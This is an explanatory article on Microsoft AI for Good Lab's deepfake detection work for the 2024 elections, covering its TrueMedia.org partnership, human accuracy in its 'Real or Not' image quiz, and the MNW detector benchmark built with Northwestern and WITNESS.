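# Microsoft AI for Good Lab's deepfake detection work for elections

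## What the lab did for the 2024 elections, and with whom

Microsoft's AI for Good Lab, headed by its chief data scientist, Juan Lavista Ferres, applies machine learning to problems in sustainability, health and humanitarian work. By early 2024, part of the lab was also working on how to tell AI-generated images, audio and video from authentic ones. Voters in more than 65 countries were due to vote between March and December, and tools for faking a candidate's face or voice had become cheap. The lab built detection models that Microsoft used itself, and the company shared models, data and staff with TrueMedia.org, a Seattle nonprofit that ran a free detection tool for journalists and later for everyone.

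AI-generated media are images, audio or video that come wholly or partly from a generative model, whether or not anyone means to deceive. A deepfake is AI-generated media that impersonates a real person, like the robocalls in a faked Joe Biden voice that reached voters before the New Hampshire primary in January 2024. Microsoft and TrueMedia often use "deepfake" for any AI-generated media. A generator is the model or service that produces the media, such as Midjourney for images. A detector is a model that estimates whether a file came from a generator.

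### How a detector works

Building a detector starts with a large collection of examples whose origin people already know: camera photographs with the label "authentic", and generator output with the label "AI-generated". The detector takes in each image as a grid of numbers, the brightness of every pixel in every colour, and turns the grid into one score, p, between 0 and 1. At the outset the scores are close to random. A training program compares each score with the label y, which is 1 for AI-generated and 0 for authentic, and works out a penalty, commonly

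−[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)].

With natural logarithms, the penalty is about 0.1 for an AI-generated picture that scores 0.9 and about 2.3 for one that scores 0.1. The program adjusts the detector's internal weights slightly to lower the penalty, then repeats the process over the collection many times.

No one specifies which features the detector should use. The penalty falls as the detector learns to respond to whatever separates the two groups, mostly artifacts, which are traces a generator leaves in its output. A careful viewer can see a few of these, but many are statistical patterns in texture or noise that no person would notice. A weakness of this method is that a newer generator may leave different or fainter traces. Generalisation is how well a detector handles generators and conditions absent from its training data.

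Users of the detector have to decide what score is high enough to act on. A lower threshold produces fewer misses (AI-generated media labelled authentic) but more false alarms (authentic media labelled AI-generated).

Microsoft had offered a similar tool before. Burt and Horvitz announced Video Authenticator in *New steps to combat disinformation* on 1 September 2020, two months before that year's US presidential election. It estimated the percentage chance that a photo, or each frame of a video as it played, had been manipulated. It looked for the blending boundary, where altered and original parts of the picture meet, and for subtle fading or greyscale elements. The developers built it with one public dataset, FaceForensics++, and tested it on another, the DeepFake Detection Challenge Dataset. Video Authenticator is a predecessor of the AI for Good Lab's detectors rather than one of them,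 because Microsoft Research originally developed the technology with the company's Responsible AI team and its advisory committee on AI ethics.

Burt and Horvitz thought it "inevitable" that deepfakes would beat conventional detection, and recommended detectors as a short-term aid. For the longer term they favoured provenance, a record of where a piece of media came from and how it was edited. In the system they announced alongside Video Authenticator, a publisher's software computes a hash of the file (a short string that changes if the file changes) and attaches it with a digital certificate. A reader program later checks the certificate and recomputes the hash. Most provenance work now follows C2PA, an open standard from a coalition that Microsoft helped to found.

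Detectors and signatures have different weaknesses. A detector works from the content alone, so it can examine any file, but its answer is always an estimate. A valid signature is much firmer evidence of who signed a file and whether it has changed since, but viewers learn almost nothing from a missing one, because most files never had a signature and people who want to deceive can remove it. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, acknowledged this limit in 2024 and proposed two supplements, invisible watermarks and "fingerprints" that match an image to a record in a secure database. A later Microsoft report on media authentication, summarised in Biometric Update's *Media authentication an emerging front in battle against deepfakes*, covers the same three methods. None of them helps much against a propagandist whose generator adds no marks. Catching those fakes requires a detector, and within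 Microsoft that work went largely to the AI for Good Lab.

### From a demonstration to the Tech Accord

The lab's first known contribution was a set of deepfake videos of Smith, which its staff made in 2023 with off-the-shelf products and less than $20 of computing time. The videos showed him giving speeches in Spanish and Mandarin, with his voice and lip movements matched to the words, though he speaks only a few words of either language. Microsoft (2024) published his account of the episode on the day of the Tech Accord, the industry agreement on election deepfakes that he helped launch in February 2024. Smith says the lab was the first to show him what the tools could do, but he attributes the agreement to a sense at the end of 2023 that everyone was talking about deepfakes and too few people were doing anything about them.

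A Politico article quoted on Microsoft's *News & features* page for the lab describes a "small engineering team" assigned to work out how to detect deepfake videos, audio clips and images, alongside the lab's work on medicine and climate. Thomas Roca is the lead author of the lab's main papers on deepfake detection.

In November 2023, Microsoft (2023) announced five steps to protect the coming elections. One of the principles behind them concerned provenance: candidates should be able to assert when content comes from their own campaign. In February 2024, 20 companies announced the Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections at the Munich Security Conference. The accord covered detection as well as provenance, and its signatories included makers of generators (OpenAI, Stability AI, ElevenLabs) and platforms where fakes spread (Meta, TikTok, X).

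The accord covers "Deceptive AI Election Content". This includes realistic AI-generated recordings and images that misrepresent the appearance, voice or actions of candidates, election officials and other key figures, as well as AI-generated material that misleads voters about when, where or how to vote. The definition is broader than deepfakes because it covers material that doesn't impersonate anyone, such as a fake notice about polling hours.

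The eight commitments are all voluntary. Smith reads the third and fourth as asking companies to improve their ability to find such content and respond to it. Under the fifth, they share information about what they detect, and the tools they develop, with other companies and suitable nonprofits. Smith promised that the lab would work with the Microsoft Threat Analysis Center (MTAC), a separate team of analysts who track foreign influence operations, "to better detect deepfakes on the internet". He gives no target for how many fakes the companies should catch or how fast, so it is hard to tell whether the promise has been kept.

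Smith (2024) gave more detail seven months later in *Securing US Elections from Nation-State Adversaries*, his written testimony to the Senate Intelligence Committee on 18 September. He stated that the lab had developed detection models for images and video and was using them to assess whether media had been generated or manipulated by AI. The models were trained on about 200,000 examples of AI and real content, and the lab kept creating sample datasets from the latest generators, which is the obvious way to help detectors generalise to new ones. This is the fullest official description of the lab's election-year detectors, but Smith gave no error rates and did not say how many files the lab had examined. He also mentioned no audio model, although Politico described audio as part of the job.

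The omission matters because Microsoft reported before Australia's May 2025 election, in *Protecting the polls in the era of AI and deepfakes* (Galligan, 2025), that voice deepfakes had been the most convincing and hardest-to-detect AI-generated content of the 2024 elections. It added that often only part of a recording was fake. A few seconds of synthetic speech can change the meaning of an otherwise authentic video, and nearly everything a detector examines in such a file is real.

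### The TrueMedia.org partnership

Most people outside Microsoft who encountered the lab's election work did so through TrueMedia.org. Oren Etzioni, a University of Washington professor who had earlier run the Allen Institute for AI, started the nonprofit in January 2024 with money from Camp.org, Uber co-founder Garrett Camp's foundation. On 2 April it released its tool and, GeekWire reported that day, reached a memorandum of understanding with Microsoft to share data and resources and collaborate on different models and approaches.

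In a letter to Senator Mark Warner that spring, Microsoft said it was supplying TrueMedia with classifiers (detectors), tools, personnel and data. TrueMedia was to use them to train its own detection models, evaluate and refine new ones, and give feedback on quality and classification methods. The two sides were also to share relevant data. Microsoft did not name the lab in the letter, but Smith told the Senate that the partnership was meant to build on the lab's work, and the lab's news page, in its summary of TrueMedia's April announcement, refers to the "deepfake detection capabilities of Microsoft's AI for Good Lab".

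The lab can fairly be credited with contributing to TrueMedia, but it would be a stretch to call TrueMedia's results the lab's own. When a user pasted in a suspicious clip, the tool combined TrueMedia's own technology with detectors from several partners to estimate the probability that the clip was fake. Besides Microsoft, GeekWire named six partners, which were Hive, Clarity, Reality Defender, OctoAI, AIorNot.com and Sensity. It is unclear from the partners' announcements which Microsoft classifiers the tool used, or whether Microsoft's data contributed more in training than its models did in use.

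TrueMedia at first restricted access to the tool, which it intended for journalists and fact-checkers. In its letter, Microsoft also listed governments and civil society groups as intended users. Etzioni wanted to be as "permissive as possible", but TrueMedia controlled access partly to keep adversaries from studying the tool and learning to evade it. That concern was reasonable, because anyone who can submit unlimited files can keep altering a fake until its score drops. Approved users could still share links to individual assessments with people who didn't have access.

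On 18 September 2024, the day of Smith's testimony, TrueMedia dropped the restriction and opened the tool to the public for free. The announcement, *TrueMedia.org Makes Deepfake Detection Tool Freely Available to Public* (2024), names Microsoft's AI for Good Lab as a collaborator and includes an endorsement from Smith. It also describes the earlier users as media organisations only, a smaller group than the one in Microsoft's letter. The US election was less than seven weeks away, and TrueMedia had evidently decided that reaching more people mattered more than keeping the tool secret.

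TrueMedia said in the same announcement that its technology had identified significant deepfakes during major events around the world. The best-described case, from the launch in April, is a video that purported to show Ukraine's top security official claiming responsibility for the 22 March attack on a Russian concert hall. TrueMedia's tool labelled the video "highly suspicious", with 100% confidence that it contained AI-generated imagery. The video was already known to be fake, so the case only demonstrated the tool. The New York Times used another staged example, a picture of Etzioni in hospital that he had made with an AI tool to show the kind of image that might swing an election if it showed a presidential candidate. Neither case is evidence that a check by TrueMedia stopped a fake from spreading. Etzioni put the tool's accuracy at about 90%.

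TrueMedia, a nonprofit, was built for the election season and did not last long after it. As it prepared to close in December 2025, Georgetown University's Massive Data Institute took over the technology and the community around it, according to TrueMedia. Lisa Singh, a computer scientist who directs the institute, leads the project. The McCourt School of Public Policy's *TrueMedia finds new home at Georgetown's McCourt School* lists Sejin Paik, formerly TrueMedia's product manager, among those who moved with it. Camp.org still provides support. The tool opened to everybody in September 2024, but access is now restricted again, and would-be users have to request beta access. Georgetown describes its collaborators as universities, public-interest organisations and nonprofits, and does not mention the Microsoft memorandum in its history of the project.

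### Microsoft's other election measures

The letter to Warner also shows that detection was a small part of Microsoft's election programme. In about May 2024, Teresa Hutson, a Microsoft vice-president, replied to nine questions from Warner about deceptive AI in elections. Asked about widely available detection tools, Hutson cited the TrueMedia partnership. Asked about internal classifiers, Hutson referred back to that answer and added that Microsoft would use such tools "as needed" when reviewing content, and that it enforces its policies on abusive content whether or not the content is AI-generated. Hutson also described detectors for AI-generated faces, but these are not the lab's either, as LinkedIn, a Microsoft subsidiary, develops them for its own use.

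Other teams ran the remaining measures. Candidates could use a web portal to report deepfakes of themselves that appeared on Microsoft services. Microsoft partnered with the camera-software company Truepic on the Content Integrity tools, which let campaigns, election authorities and selected newsrooms attach signed provenance records to their own authentic images and video. Anyone could use a companion tool to check a file for such a record. MTAC published reports on Russian, Iranian and Chinese operations. Other staff trained political parties and officials; Smith counted more than 150 sessions in 23 countries by September. They also went to both US party conventions, as Microsoft's *Combatting AI Deepfakes* (2024) had announced in July.

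The lab contributed to the public awareness campaign "Check. Recheck. Vote." by building the "Real or Not" quiz that the campaign promoted. Smith reported that the campaigns outside the United States had reached more than 350 million people and drawn almost three million engagements. These advertising figures cover the campaign as a whole, not the quiz alone.

### Effects on the elections, and the lab's role since

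Nearly all of this comes from Microsoft, TrueMedia or Georgetown describing their own work. Their statements are decent evidence that the companies made commitments, that the memorandum existed and that certain people could use the tool from certain dates. They are poor evidence of any effect on an election, and the partners mostly did not claim one. Smith testified in September 2024 that AI had so far proved "less impactful than many had feared" and that Microsoft had seen no impactful use of it in the US campaign. His testimony is equally consistent with the defences having worked and with few people having mounted a serious attack of this kind that year.

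Smith's own examples suggest a third possibility, that much of the deception could not be caught by a detector. The Russian operations he described in most detail relied on staged videos. One purportedly showed Ukrainian soldiers burning an effigy of Donald Trump. Another, which received at least five million impressions, showed supposed supporters of Kamala Harris assaulting a supposed Trump supporter. Even a perfect detector would classify camera footage of people acting as authentic, which would not tell viewers whether the event really happened.

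The lab kept working on detection after the 2024 elections. In 2025, Galligan described the lab as "continuously refining image detection models". That July, Lavista Ferres announced a test set, built with Northwestern University and the human rights group WITNESS, for evaluating detectors, according to Biometric Update's *New Microsoft benchmark for evaluating deepfake detection prioritizes breadth*.

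Microsoft's public emphasis shifted for the US midterms of November 2026. On 15 September 2026, it published "2026 midterm elections: Helping voters navigate election information in the age of AI" by Ginny Badanes, who runs its Tech for Society group. Microsoft summarized its 2026 plans in one sentence covering support for election officials and campaigns, a stronger "information ecosystem" and civic participation. Microsoft's *AI literacy for voters* reuses the 2024 slogan, but most of its advice is now about whether to trust a chatbot's answers on polling places or candidates. To identify fakes, it advises voters to look for the original recording and check AI labels or provenance where a platform shows them, rather than rely on appearance. It doesn't offer voters a detector or mention the lab, though Microsoft may still use the lab's models internally, as it did in 2024.

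## How well people recognised AI-generated images in the lab's quiz

In the "Real or Not" quiz, a player sees 15 images one at a time and decides whether each is real or AI-generated. Microsoft promoted the quiz in 2024 to show voters how hard the task can be, and the lab used the answers as research data. Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues (2025) reported in *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images* that players were right 62% of the time. The paper came out in July 2025, almost a year after people played the quiz, and news sites soon repeated the figure, sometimes inaccurately.

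### What the players saw

Each game showed images chosen at random from a pool of about 350 copyright-free real images and 700 AI-generated ones. Most of the AI-generated images came from diffusion models, which start with random noise and remove it step by step until a picture matching the prompt is left. The lab used DALL-E 3, Midjourney v6, Amazon Titan v1 and two versions of Stable Diffusion. It also included some faces made with generative adversarial networks (GANs), an older method in which one network produces images and a second learns to tell them from real ones.

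The pool also contained inpaintings, which are real photographs with one region replaced by AI-generated content. To make them, the lab randomly selected an object in a photograph, used one model to describe it, and used Stable Diffusion XL to generate a replacement from the description.

The lab mixed images with obvious artifacts and more challenging ones, rather than using only its most deceptive fakes, aiming to reflect the average AI output people are likely to see. Nobody had measured in advance how hard each image was, and the mix differed between generators, so Roca and colleagues warn against using the results to rank generators.

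Roca and colleagues' analysis covers 1 to 8 August 2024, when about 12,500 people completed 17,340 games and made roughly 287,000 judgements. At 15 images per game, 17,340 games would produce only 260,100 judgements. Unfinished games would be the natural explanation for the other 27,000, but the researchers say they left those out, and they give no other reason. The gap probably matters little, because even if all the extra answers had been random guesses, accuracy on the rest would be about 63% instead of 62%.

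### A fair comparison with guessing

Players correctly identified 121,735 of the 193,779 AI-generated images they saw, or 63%. Roca and colleagues describe this as only slightly better than flipping a coin. But AI-generated images made up about 67.5% of what players saw, so someone who answered "AI" every time would have scored about 67%, better than the players did. A GeekWire reporter who took the quiz several times had a best score of 67%, no higher than that strategy would score on average.

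This doesn't show that the players were worse than guessers, because someone who always answers "AI" gets every real photograph wrong and isn't distinguishing between the two kinds of image. Calculating the players' accuracy on each kind separately helps show whether they could tell them apart.

Players got about 110,000 of the 287,000 judgements wrong and about 177,000 right. The correct answers include 121,735 on AI-generated images, which leaves about 55,300 correct out of 93,200 judgements of real images, or 59%. The average of this and the 63% accuracy on AI-generated images is 61%.

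That average is the right number to set against a coin flip. Suppose a player ignores the images and answers "AI" with probability q. The player will be right on a share q of the AI-generated images and a share 1 − q of the real ones, and the average of the two is

(q + 1 − q) / 2 = 1/2,

whatever q is. The same player's raw score could be anywhere from 32.5% to 67.5%, depending only on how often the player says "AI". So the players were about 11 percentage points better than guessing. The paper's description of a modest ability holds up, although the 62% is not the best evidence for it. Players answered "AI" only about 56% of the time, which suggests that few of them were exploiting the mix.

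The 62% is also a share of answers, not of people. The headline of PetaPixel's *A Little Over 50% of People Can Recognize AI Images* (2025) confuses the two. If 62% of people could tell real images from AI-generated ones every time and the rest guessed at random, the overall score would be 81%. A single game wouldn't show who has the skill either, since someone guessing at random gets nine or more out of 15 right in about 30% of games. PC Gamer's *Microsoft study suggests folks can't spot the difference* (2025) carries a correction because its original headline could be read as meaning that people were wrong 62% of the time.

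Microsoft has also misreported average accuracy as a share of people. On its page *Building trust with ethical AI*, it says that only 61% of participants in "a recent study" could distinguish real photos from AI-generated ones. It doesn't name the study, but the figure and wording match the University of Waterloo's *Can you tell AI-generated people from real ones*, about an experiment with 260 people and 20 pictures. According to Högemann, Betke and Thomas (2025), in *What you see is not what you get anymore*, the 61% was the participants' average accuracy, which was 68.5% on real images and 52.6% on AI-generated ones.

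### Which images fooled people

Players did best with pictures of people, judging 65% correctly, and worst with landscapes, at 59%. Roca and colleagues suggest that humans are so good at reading faces that they notice when something is off. This explanation is incomplete, because the GAN images were all faces and players got them wrong 55% of the time.

The paper's other explanation, based on style, fits better. Developers often tune diffusion models towards pictures that people rate as attractive, and the results tend to look like studio photography. Players seem to have learned to recognise that look, as they found DALL-E 3, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion images easier to identify. The GANs were trained on more ordinary photographs, and their faces look like snapshots. If this is right, many players were recognising a style rather than finding errors, and anyone can remove that cue by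 prompting a generator for an amateur look. Roca and colleagues show examples of this from a newer generator, Flux, but didn't use them in the quiz.

The success rate for inpaintings was also below 50%. This is unsurprising, since players have to find the one AI-generated region in an otherwise real photograph. This result is arguably the most worrying for elections, because a propagandist can use inpainting to add a person to a real photograph or remove one.

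The three images that players misjudged most often were all real and came from the US national archives. TechSpot reports that players identified them correctly about 12%, 14% and 18% of the time. The image with the lowest score, 12.6%, shows American troops in Afghanistan under odd light, beside a helicopter whose rotor blades look frozen because of a fast shutter speed. The two AI-generated images that players misjudged most often, with 21% and 23% correct answers, came from Amazon's Titan, which was given a reference image as well as a prompt and so could copy the image's composition and style.

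The lab also compared the 10% of AI-generated images that players spotted most often with the 10% they missed most often. The images spotted most often had higher values on every image-quality measure except dynamic range, but Roca and colleagues doubt that viewers can see differences of this size.

They conclude that the public needs watermarks, signed provenance and detectors, and they report over 95% accuracy for a detector the lab was developing.

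### Why other experiments got different scores

Roca and colleagues consider their result in line with earlier work, including *Seeing is not always believing* (2023). More recent scores vary much more. *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (Pavão, December 2025) reported 54%, close to chance. *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues, 2025) describes a much larger experiment by Matthew Groh's group at Northwestern University, which found about 75%. *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (Kim and Kim, 2026) reported 85%. The last column below averages accuracy on the two kinds of image, so that the proportion of each in a test doesn't distort the comparison.

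| Experiment | Subjects of the images | AI-generated | Real | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pavão | Single men and women | 52% | 56% | 54% |
| Roca and colleagues | People, landscapes and others | 63% | 59% | 61% |
| *Seeing is not always believing* | People, landscapes and objects | 56% | 67% | 61% |
| University of Waterloo | People | 53% | 69% | 61% |
| Kamali and colleagues | People, alone and in groups | 76% | 74% | 75% |
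| Kim and Kim | Portraits | 85% | 86% | 85% |

Some accounts put the Northwestern result higher still. Kellogg Insight's *When Put to the Test, Are We Any Good* (2025) reports that people could tell real from fake in "about five out of every six images", which sounds like 83% accuracy, but it also gives the actual accuracy, 76% and 74%. The "five out of six" figure probably comes from a separate finding that 17% of the AI-generated images fooled people at rates consistent with guessing. If so, it is the share of images on which people beat chance.

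The Northwestern test was harder than the lab's quiz in its choice of images. Kamali and colleagues picked 450 AI-generated images from more than 3,000, choosing ones that didn't look fake at first glance. They also excluded from the analysis any image with more than 90% correct answers. Participants still scored about 14 points higher than the lab's players. One likely reason is that every picture showed people, and none was a GAN face or an inpainted photograph. Another is that participants learned the correct answer after each image. At first they called 63% of images fake, but this bias shrank after a few images.

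But feedback may not account for much of the gap. In *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination*, Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues (2026) tested 32 US intelligence analysts on images from the same collection, apparently without telling them the answers as they went. The analysts averaged 72% before training, about the same as the public. A 30-minute lesson on artifacts raised their accuracy by 9 percentage points, mostly because they rejected fewer real photographs.

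Participants in the Northwestern group's research also did worse with less time, identifying 72% of AI-generated images when they had one second to look and 82% when they had 20 seconds. People scrolling through a feed rarely look that long, and unlike quiz players, they aren't usually on the alert for fakes. In *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation* (2025), people were consistently less accurate once images had been sent over the internet or re-digitised. A voter also normally sees a caption, an account name and other people's replies, which can expose a fake or make it more convincing. The lab's players had none of these, and no election story to weigh the picture against, so their score doesn't measure how often voters fall for fakes.

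The players were volunteers, not a representative sample of voters. Some perhaps took part because Microsoft's president had advertised the quiz on LinkedIn, and the lab collected no personal data to show how players differed from the public. Age alone could make a large difference. In Kim and Kim's experiment, accuracy among phone users fell by about 0.6 points for each year of age, or about 24 points over 40 years. Volunteers who follow technology news probably do better than average. *A Representative Study on Human Detection of Artificially Generated Media Across Countries* (2023) avoided this problem by using representative samples, and its participants rated AI-generated media as more likely to be human-made than machine-made.

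The choice of images seems to have affected people's scores the most. Pavão wanted difficult cases, so he ran each Midjourney v7 prompt several times and kept the most realistic result. The Northwestern group tested the effect of such selection by generating 482 new images from the prompts behind 39 of its hand-picked ones and keeping them all. The hand-picked images were harder to spot than 84% of the new ones. Pavão's 54% is therefore a reasonable estimate for a careful forger's best work but a poor one for AI-generated images in general.

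People don't always score lower on images from newer generators. Roca and colleagues assumed that their 62% overstated what people could do by 2025, because generators had improved, but Kim and Kim's participants scored 85% on portraits from ChatGPT-4o and Imagen 3, both newer than anything in the quiz. Two thirds of the portraits were AI-generated, as in the quiz. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) reports, from a later analysis of the data, that accuracy was almost the same on real and AI-generated portraits, so the mix can't explain the high score. Participants most often said they had relied on texture, a painting-like look or intuition. These are again matters of style, and it may have helped that the real portraits were ordinary photographs from Flickr.

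A single generator can also lower the average recognition rate. Högemann and colleagues showed 104 people images of landscapes, buildings and interiors, with five images from each of five generators. Participants identified 63.7% of the AI-generated images overall but only 29% of those from FLUX.1-dev, which means they averaged about 72% on the other four generators.

In the summer of 2024, a Microsoft survey separate from the lab's study produced the starkest contrast with the quiz results. It showed 14,800 people in 15 countries nine images, which came from the quiz, according to Microsoft's *Safer Internet Day 2025* (2025). Microsoft's *Global Online Safety Survey* (2025) reports that respondents got 38% right, with scores for individual images ranging from 20% to 63%. Some of the difference may be because the respondents were a different group from the quiz's players. But people would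 score about 50% by guessing, so these nine images must have misled respondents unless the survey counted "don't know" as a wrong answer.

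## The test set built with Northwestern University and WITNESS

The lab reported over 95% accuracy for its own detector, but detectors can generalise poorly, so such a figure depends heavily on which generators produced the test images. In July 2025, eight months after the US election, the lab, Northwestern University and the human rights nonprofit WITNESS published the Microsoft-Northwestern-WITNESS (MNW) benchmark, a test set meant to expose this weakness.

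### Many generators, few samples from each

Roca, Postiglione and colleagues (2025), in *Introducing the MNW Benchmark for AI Forensics*, argue that older test sets had many samples but covered few generation methods. DeeperForensics-1, from 2020, has 60,000 videos, but all its fakes came from one technique. This mattered less when most fakes came from GANs. Newer sets include fakes from diffusion models, but usually only from a few open-source ones. Roca and colleagues cite a set from April 2025 that covers eight diffusion generators, half of them versions of Stable Diffusion. They prefer a small sample from each of as many generators as possible.

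Some simple statistics support them. Suppose a detector's true detection rate varies between generators with standard deviation τ, and a tester takes n images from each of G generators. The expected squared error of the measured average is roughly

τ²/G + p(1 − p)/(Gn),

where p is the average detection rate. Taking more images from the same generators shrinks only the second term. With 10,750 images, an average rate of 80% and a spread of 20 points between generators, the second term accounts for an error of about 0.4 points however the tester divides the images. The first accounts for about 7 points with eight generators and 3 points with 43.

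The formula assumes that the generators are a random draw from those in use, which favors the benchmark. About a quarter of its image generators are versions of Stable Diffusion or Flux, and their artifacts presumably overlap. The average also weights every generator equally, so a detector could score well overall but miss fakes from the generator a particular propagandist prefers.

### What the first release contained

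| Part | Generators | Samples from each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audio | 40 | 250, plus three altered copies of each | 40,000 |
| Images | 43 | 250 | 10,750 |
| Images altered to mislead detectors | not stated | not stated | 250 |
| AI videos | 13 | 10 | 130 |
| Deepfake videos | 14 | 10 | 140 |

These counts come from the paper's text, but its lists include 44 image generators and only 12 deepfake video generators. The figure of 44 is probably right, because a later study counted 11,250 images, which equals 250 from each of 44 generators plus the 250 altered images. Audio makes up more than three quarters of the files, so a single score for the whole benchmark would mostly reflect performance on audio.

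Northwestern's researchers made the audio with 40 voice-generation methods. For each method, they picked 250 transcripts at random from an English speech collection and generated a clip of each. They used voices that came with the software where possible. Otherwise they chose from a list of 206 dead people, because the ethics boards that oversee research on human subjects don't cover the dead. They then made three more copies of each clip: one with random noise, one with a recorded background sound and one stretched in time. The copies show whether a detector that identifies a clean clip as fake still does so after a simple alteration.

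Sixteen of the 40 methods date from 2024 or 2025, so the audio is reasonably current. But the list includes four versions of one older system, Tacotron 2, and omits ElevenLabs, one of the best-known commercial voice-cloning services. The clips are short, with a median length of 2.6 seconds, and Roca and colleagues describe none that mix real and synthetic speech. Microsoft reported that the voice deepfakes of 2024 were often only partly fake, so the audio set seems to omit an important kind of election fake.

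Microsoft supplied the images and videos. The image generators range from older models such as DALL-E 2 to ones that were new in mid-2025, including Midjourney v7 and Google's Imagen 4. The lab left out still images from GANs because those are easy to find elsewhere.

The benchmark treats inpainting with Flux and inpainting with Stable Diffusion XL as two separate generators. Inpainting leaves different artifacts than generating a whole image does, and Roca and colleagues say that inpaintings are generally harder to detect. Inpaintings also fooled most players in the lab's quiz, so a separate score for each inpainting method is useful.

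The 250 altered images come from attacks designed with access to a detector's inner workings. Such attacks usually target one detector, but the lab found that they partly work on others. Testers should report results for these images separately, because they make up only about 2% of the image set and a detector could fail on all of them with little effect on its overall score. Roca and colleagues also stress that real-world fakes circulate in compressed, resized or cropped form. They describe altered copies in the audio set, but no compressed, resized or cropped copies in the image set.

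The video part separates AI videos, in which a model generated every frame, from deepfake videos, which impersonate a speaker. All the listed deepfake systems synchronise lips to a soundtrack or animate a face. None swaps one person's face for another's, although Microsoft includes face-swapping in its definition of "deepfake" on the benchmark's page. The lab removed the soundtracks because the audio set covers sound, so nobody can use these videos to test whether a detector can identify a mismatch between voice and lips.

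Ten videos per generator is also a very small sample. If a detector catches eight out of ten, its true detection rate for that generator could plausibly be from 49% to 94%. Roca and colleagues point out that ten videos contain about 1,200 frames, which they consider enough to get a sense of a detector's performance. But frames from the same video look alike, so they amount to far fewer than 1,200 independent tests. The results for all 27 video generators together are more reliable than the result for any one of them.

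### Northwestern's service for journalists

The Northwestern Security and AI Lab, led by V.S. Subrahmanian, also runs the Global Online Deepfake Detection System (GODDS), a free service for journalists who need to check a file. Unlike the benchmark, GODDS was available to journalists before the 2024 US election, having opened that July. According to Northwestern Engineering's *Deepfake-Detection System Is Now Live* (2024), Subrahmanian's group started it after finding that even the best publicly available detectors did not meet the standard of proof that journalists and US courts need.

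A journalist uploads a file and can add what they know about its origin. According to *GODDS* (Postiglione, Baldwin and colleagues, 2025), the system then runs a suite of detectors, extracts the file's metadata, transcribes any speech and translates it if necessary, and does a reverse image search. It also collects news articles, Reddit posts and Wikidata entries about the person shown. An analyst reviews all this and writes a report. At launch, Northwestern aimed to email the report within 24 hours.

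The paper's example is the faked Biden robocall. The analyst sees the verdicts of 20 audio detectors and how reliable each detector's "fake" and "real" verdicts have been. Several detectors with good records flagged the call as fake, but some suggested it could be authentic. A newsroom that had access to only one of the latter could have wrongly reported that the call was real.

GODDS relies on context, but little public information exists about most people, so it concentrates on prominent people, organisations and events. A candidate for a local office might not qualify. By early 2025 it had served more than 50 journalists from 12 countries. Postiglione and colleagues say that all the feedback was positive, but they give no error rate. The service is still open only to working journalists, according to Northwestern Security & AI Lab's *Global Online Deepfake Detection System*.

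### WITNESS's cases and their labels

WITNESS contributed media that journalists and human rights defenders had come across and doubted. The cases come from its Deepfakes Rapid Response Force, which connects journalists and fact-checkers with specialists in media forensics and deepfakes, according to WITNESS's *Our Work on AI*. Partner organisations submit a suspicious file, the specialists analyse it, and the Force sends an assessment to the local journalists or fact-checkers. WITNESS's *Expression of interest*, a form for prospective members, says that the specialists use their own judgement and take on some of the most difficult cases. During the Force's pilot, about 40 experts from research and industry examined dozens of clips, according to GIJN, a network for investigative journalists. Shirin Anlen, who managed the project, told GIJN that audio fakes seemed the easiest to make and the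 hardest to detect.

Each case in the benchmark has one of three labels. "Likely manipulated" means the experts found evidence of AI manipulation. "Likely authentic" means they looked for such evidence and found none. "Inconsistent" means they couldn't reach a conclusion, for instance because the file was heavily compressed or they lacked knowledge of the language or context. One "likely authentic" case is a video that the Rapid Support Forces, a Sudanese paramilitary group, posted on Twitter in July 2023.

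These cases are the most realistic part of the benchmark, and they complement WITNESS's TRIED criteria, which judge detectors on accessibility and fairness as well as performance. But their labels are expert opinions, whereas the generated files are known to be fake because the benchmark's makers produced them. If a fake fooled the experts, its label is "likely authentic", and a detector that correctly flags it appears to raise a false alarm. The labels may also depend partly on detectors, since the Force gives its partners access to detection tools as well as experts. If so, a detector that helped produce a label would be tested partly against its own output.

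Because the Force prefers difficult cases, error rates on them are also a poor guide to ordinary use. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (2025) covers a wider range of cases, drawn from media that users of social networks and TrueMedia.org had flagged as suspicious.

### The spring 2026 update

A broad benchmark goes out of date quickly, so its makers promised regular additions and invited developers of generators to contribute samples. Updates are scheduled for every spring and autumn, according to daily.dev's *MNW Deepfake Detector Tracks Evolving AI Artifacts*, a summary of an IEEE Spectrum article. Microsoft dates the latest update to spring 2026. On its page, Microsoft also says that the team has tried to document each generator's release date and origin, and warns that some of these details may be wrong.

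The page doesn't list the changes, but a copy of the benchmark that someone uploaded to the model-sharing site Hugging Face gives an idea of their size. The copy, titled *MNW Benchmark Dataset*, cites a 2026 paper on the benchmark and lists 15,250 images, 4,000 more than the first release. That is enough for 16 more generators at 250 images each. If the copy is accurate, the set now covers about 60 image generators.

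### Misses without false alarms

The generated part of the benchmark contains no authentic media. Biometric Update described the samples as a mixture of real, AI-generated and manipulated content, but only WITNESS's cases count as real. The Hugging Face copy has no other folder of authentic files, and its image labels are "typically fake".

The benchmark can therefore measure misses but not false alarms. A program that answers "AI-generated" to everything would get a perfect score on the generated files. The lab's quiz had a milder version of this problem. Many older test sets and some new ones include authentic media. *The DeepSpeak Dataset* (2026), for example, pairs over 50 hours of deepfakes from 14 video generators and three voice-cloning systems with over 50 hours of real recordings of 500 people. The paper reports that existing detectors failed to generalise to the dataset without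 retraining, which supports the case for up-to-date tests.

Published scores on the MNW benchmark are hard to interpret because it has no authentic images. Tasnim, Uddin and Malik (2026), in *Diversity Matters*, tested 13 existing detectors and one of their own on the benchmark's images and an equal number of authentic photographs from ImageNet, an older collection of web images. Guessing would score 50% on this even mix. The existing detectors were between 40% and 61% accurate, and the new detector reached 85%. The table shows the new detector and four of the others, under the paper's abbreviations.

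| Detector | Accuracy on older, mainly GAN images | Accuracy on older diffusion images | Accuracy on MNW images | AUC on MNW images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FatF | 98.5% | 93.8% | 43.4% | 11.7% |
| NPR | 92.8% | 95.3% | 41.4% | 5.5% |
| FrqNet | 91.4% | 88.8% | 40.1% | 3.6% |
| RCLip | 80.3% | 89.5% | 60.7% | 76.3% |
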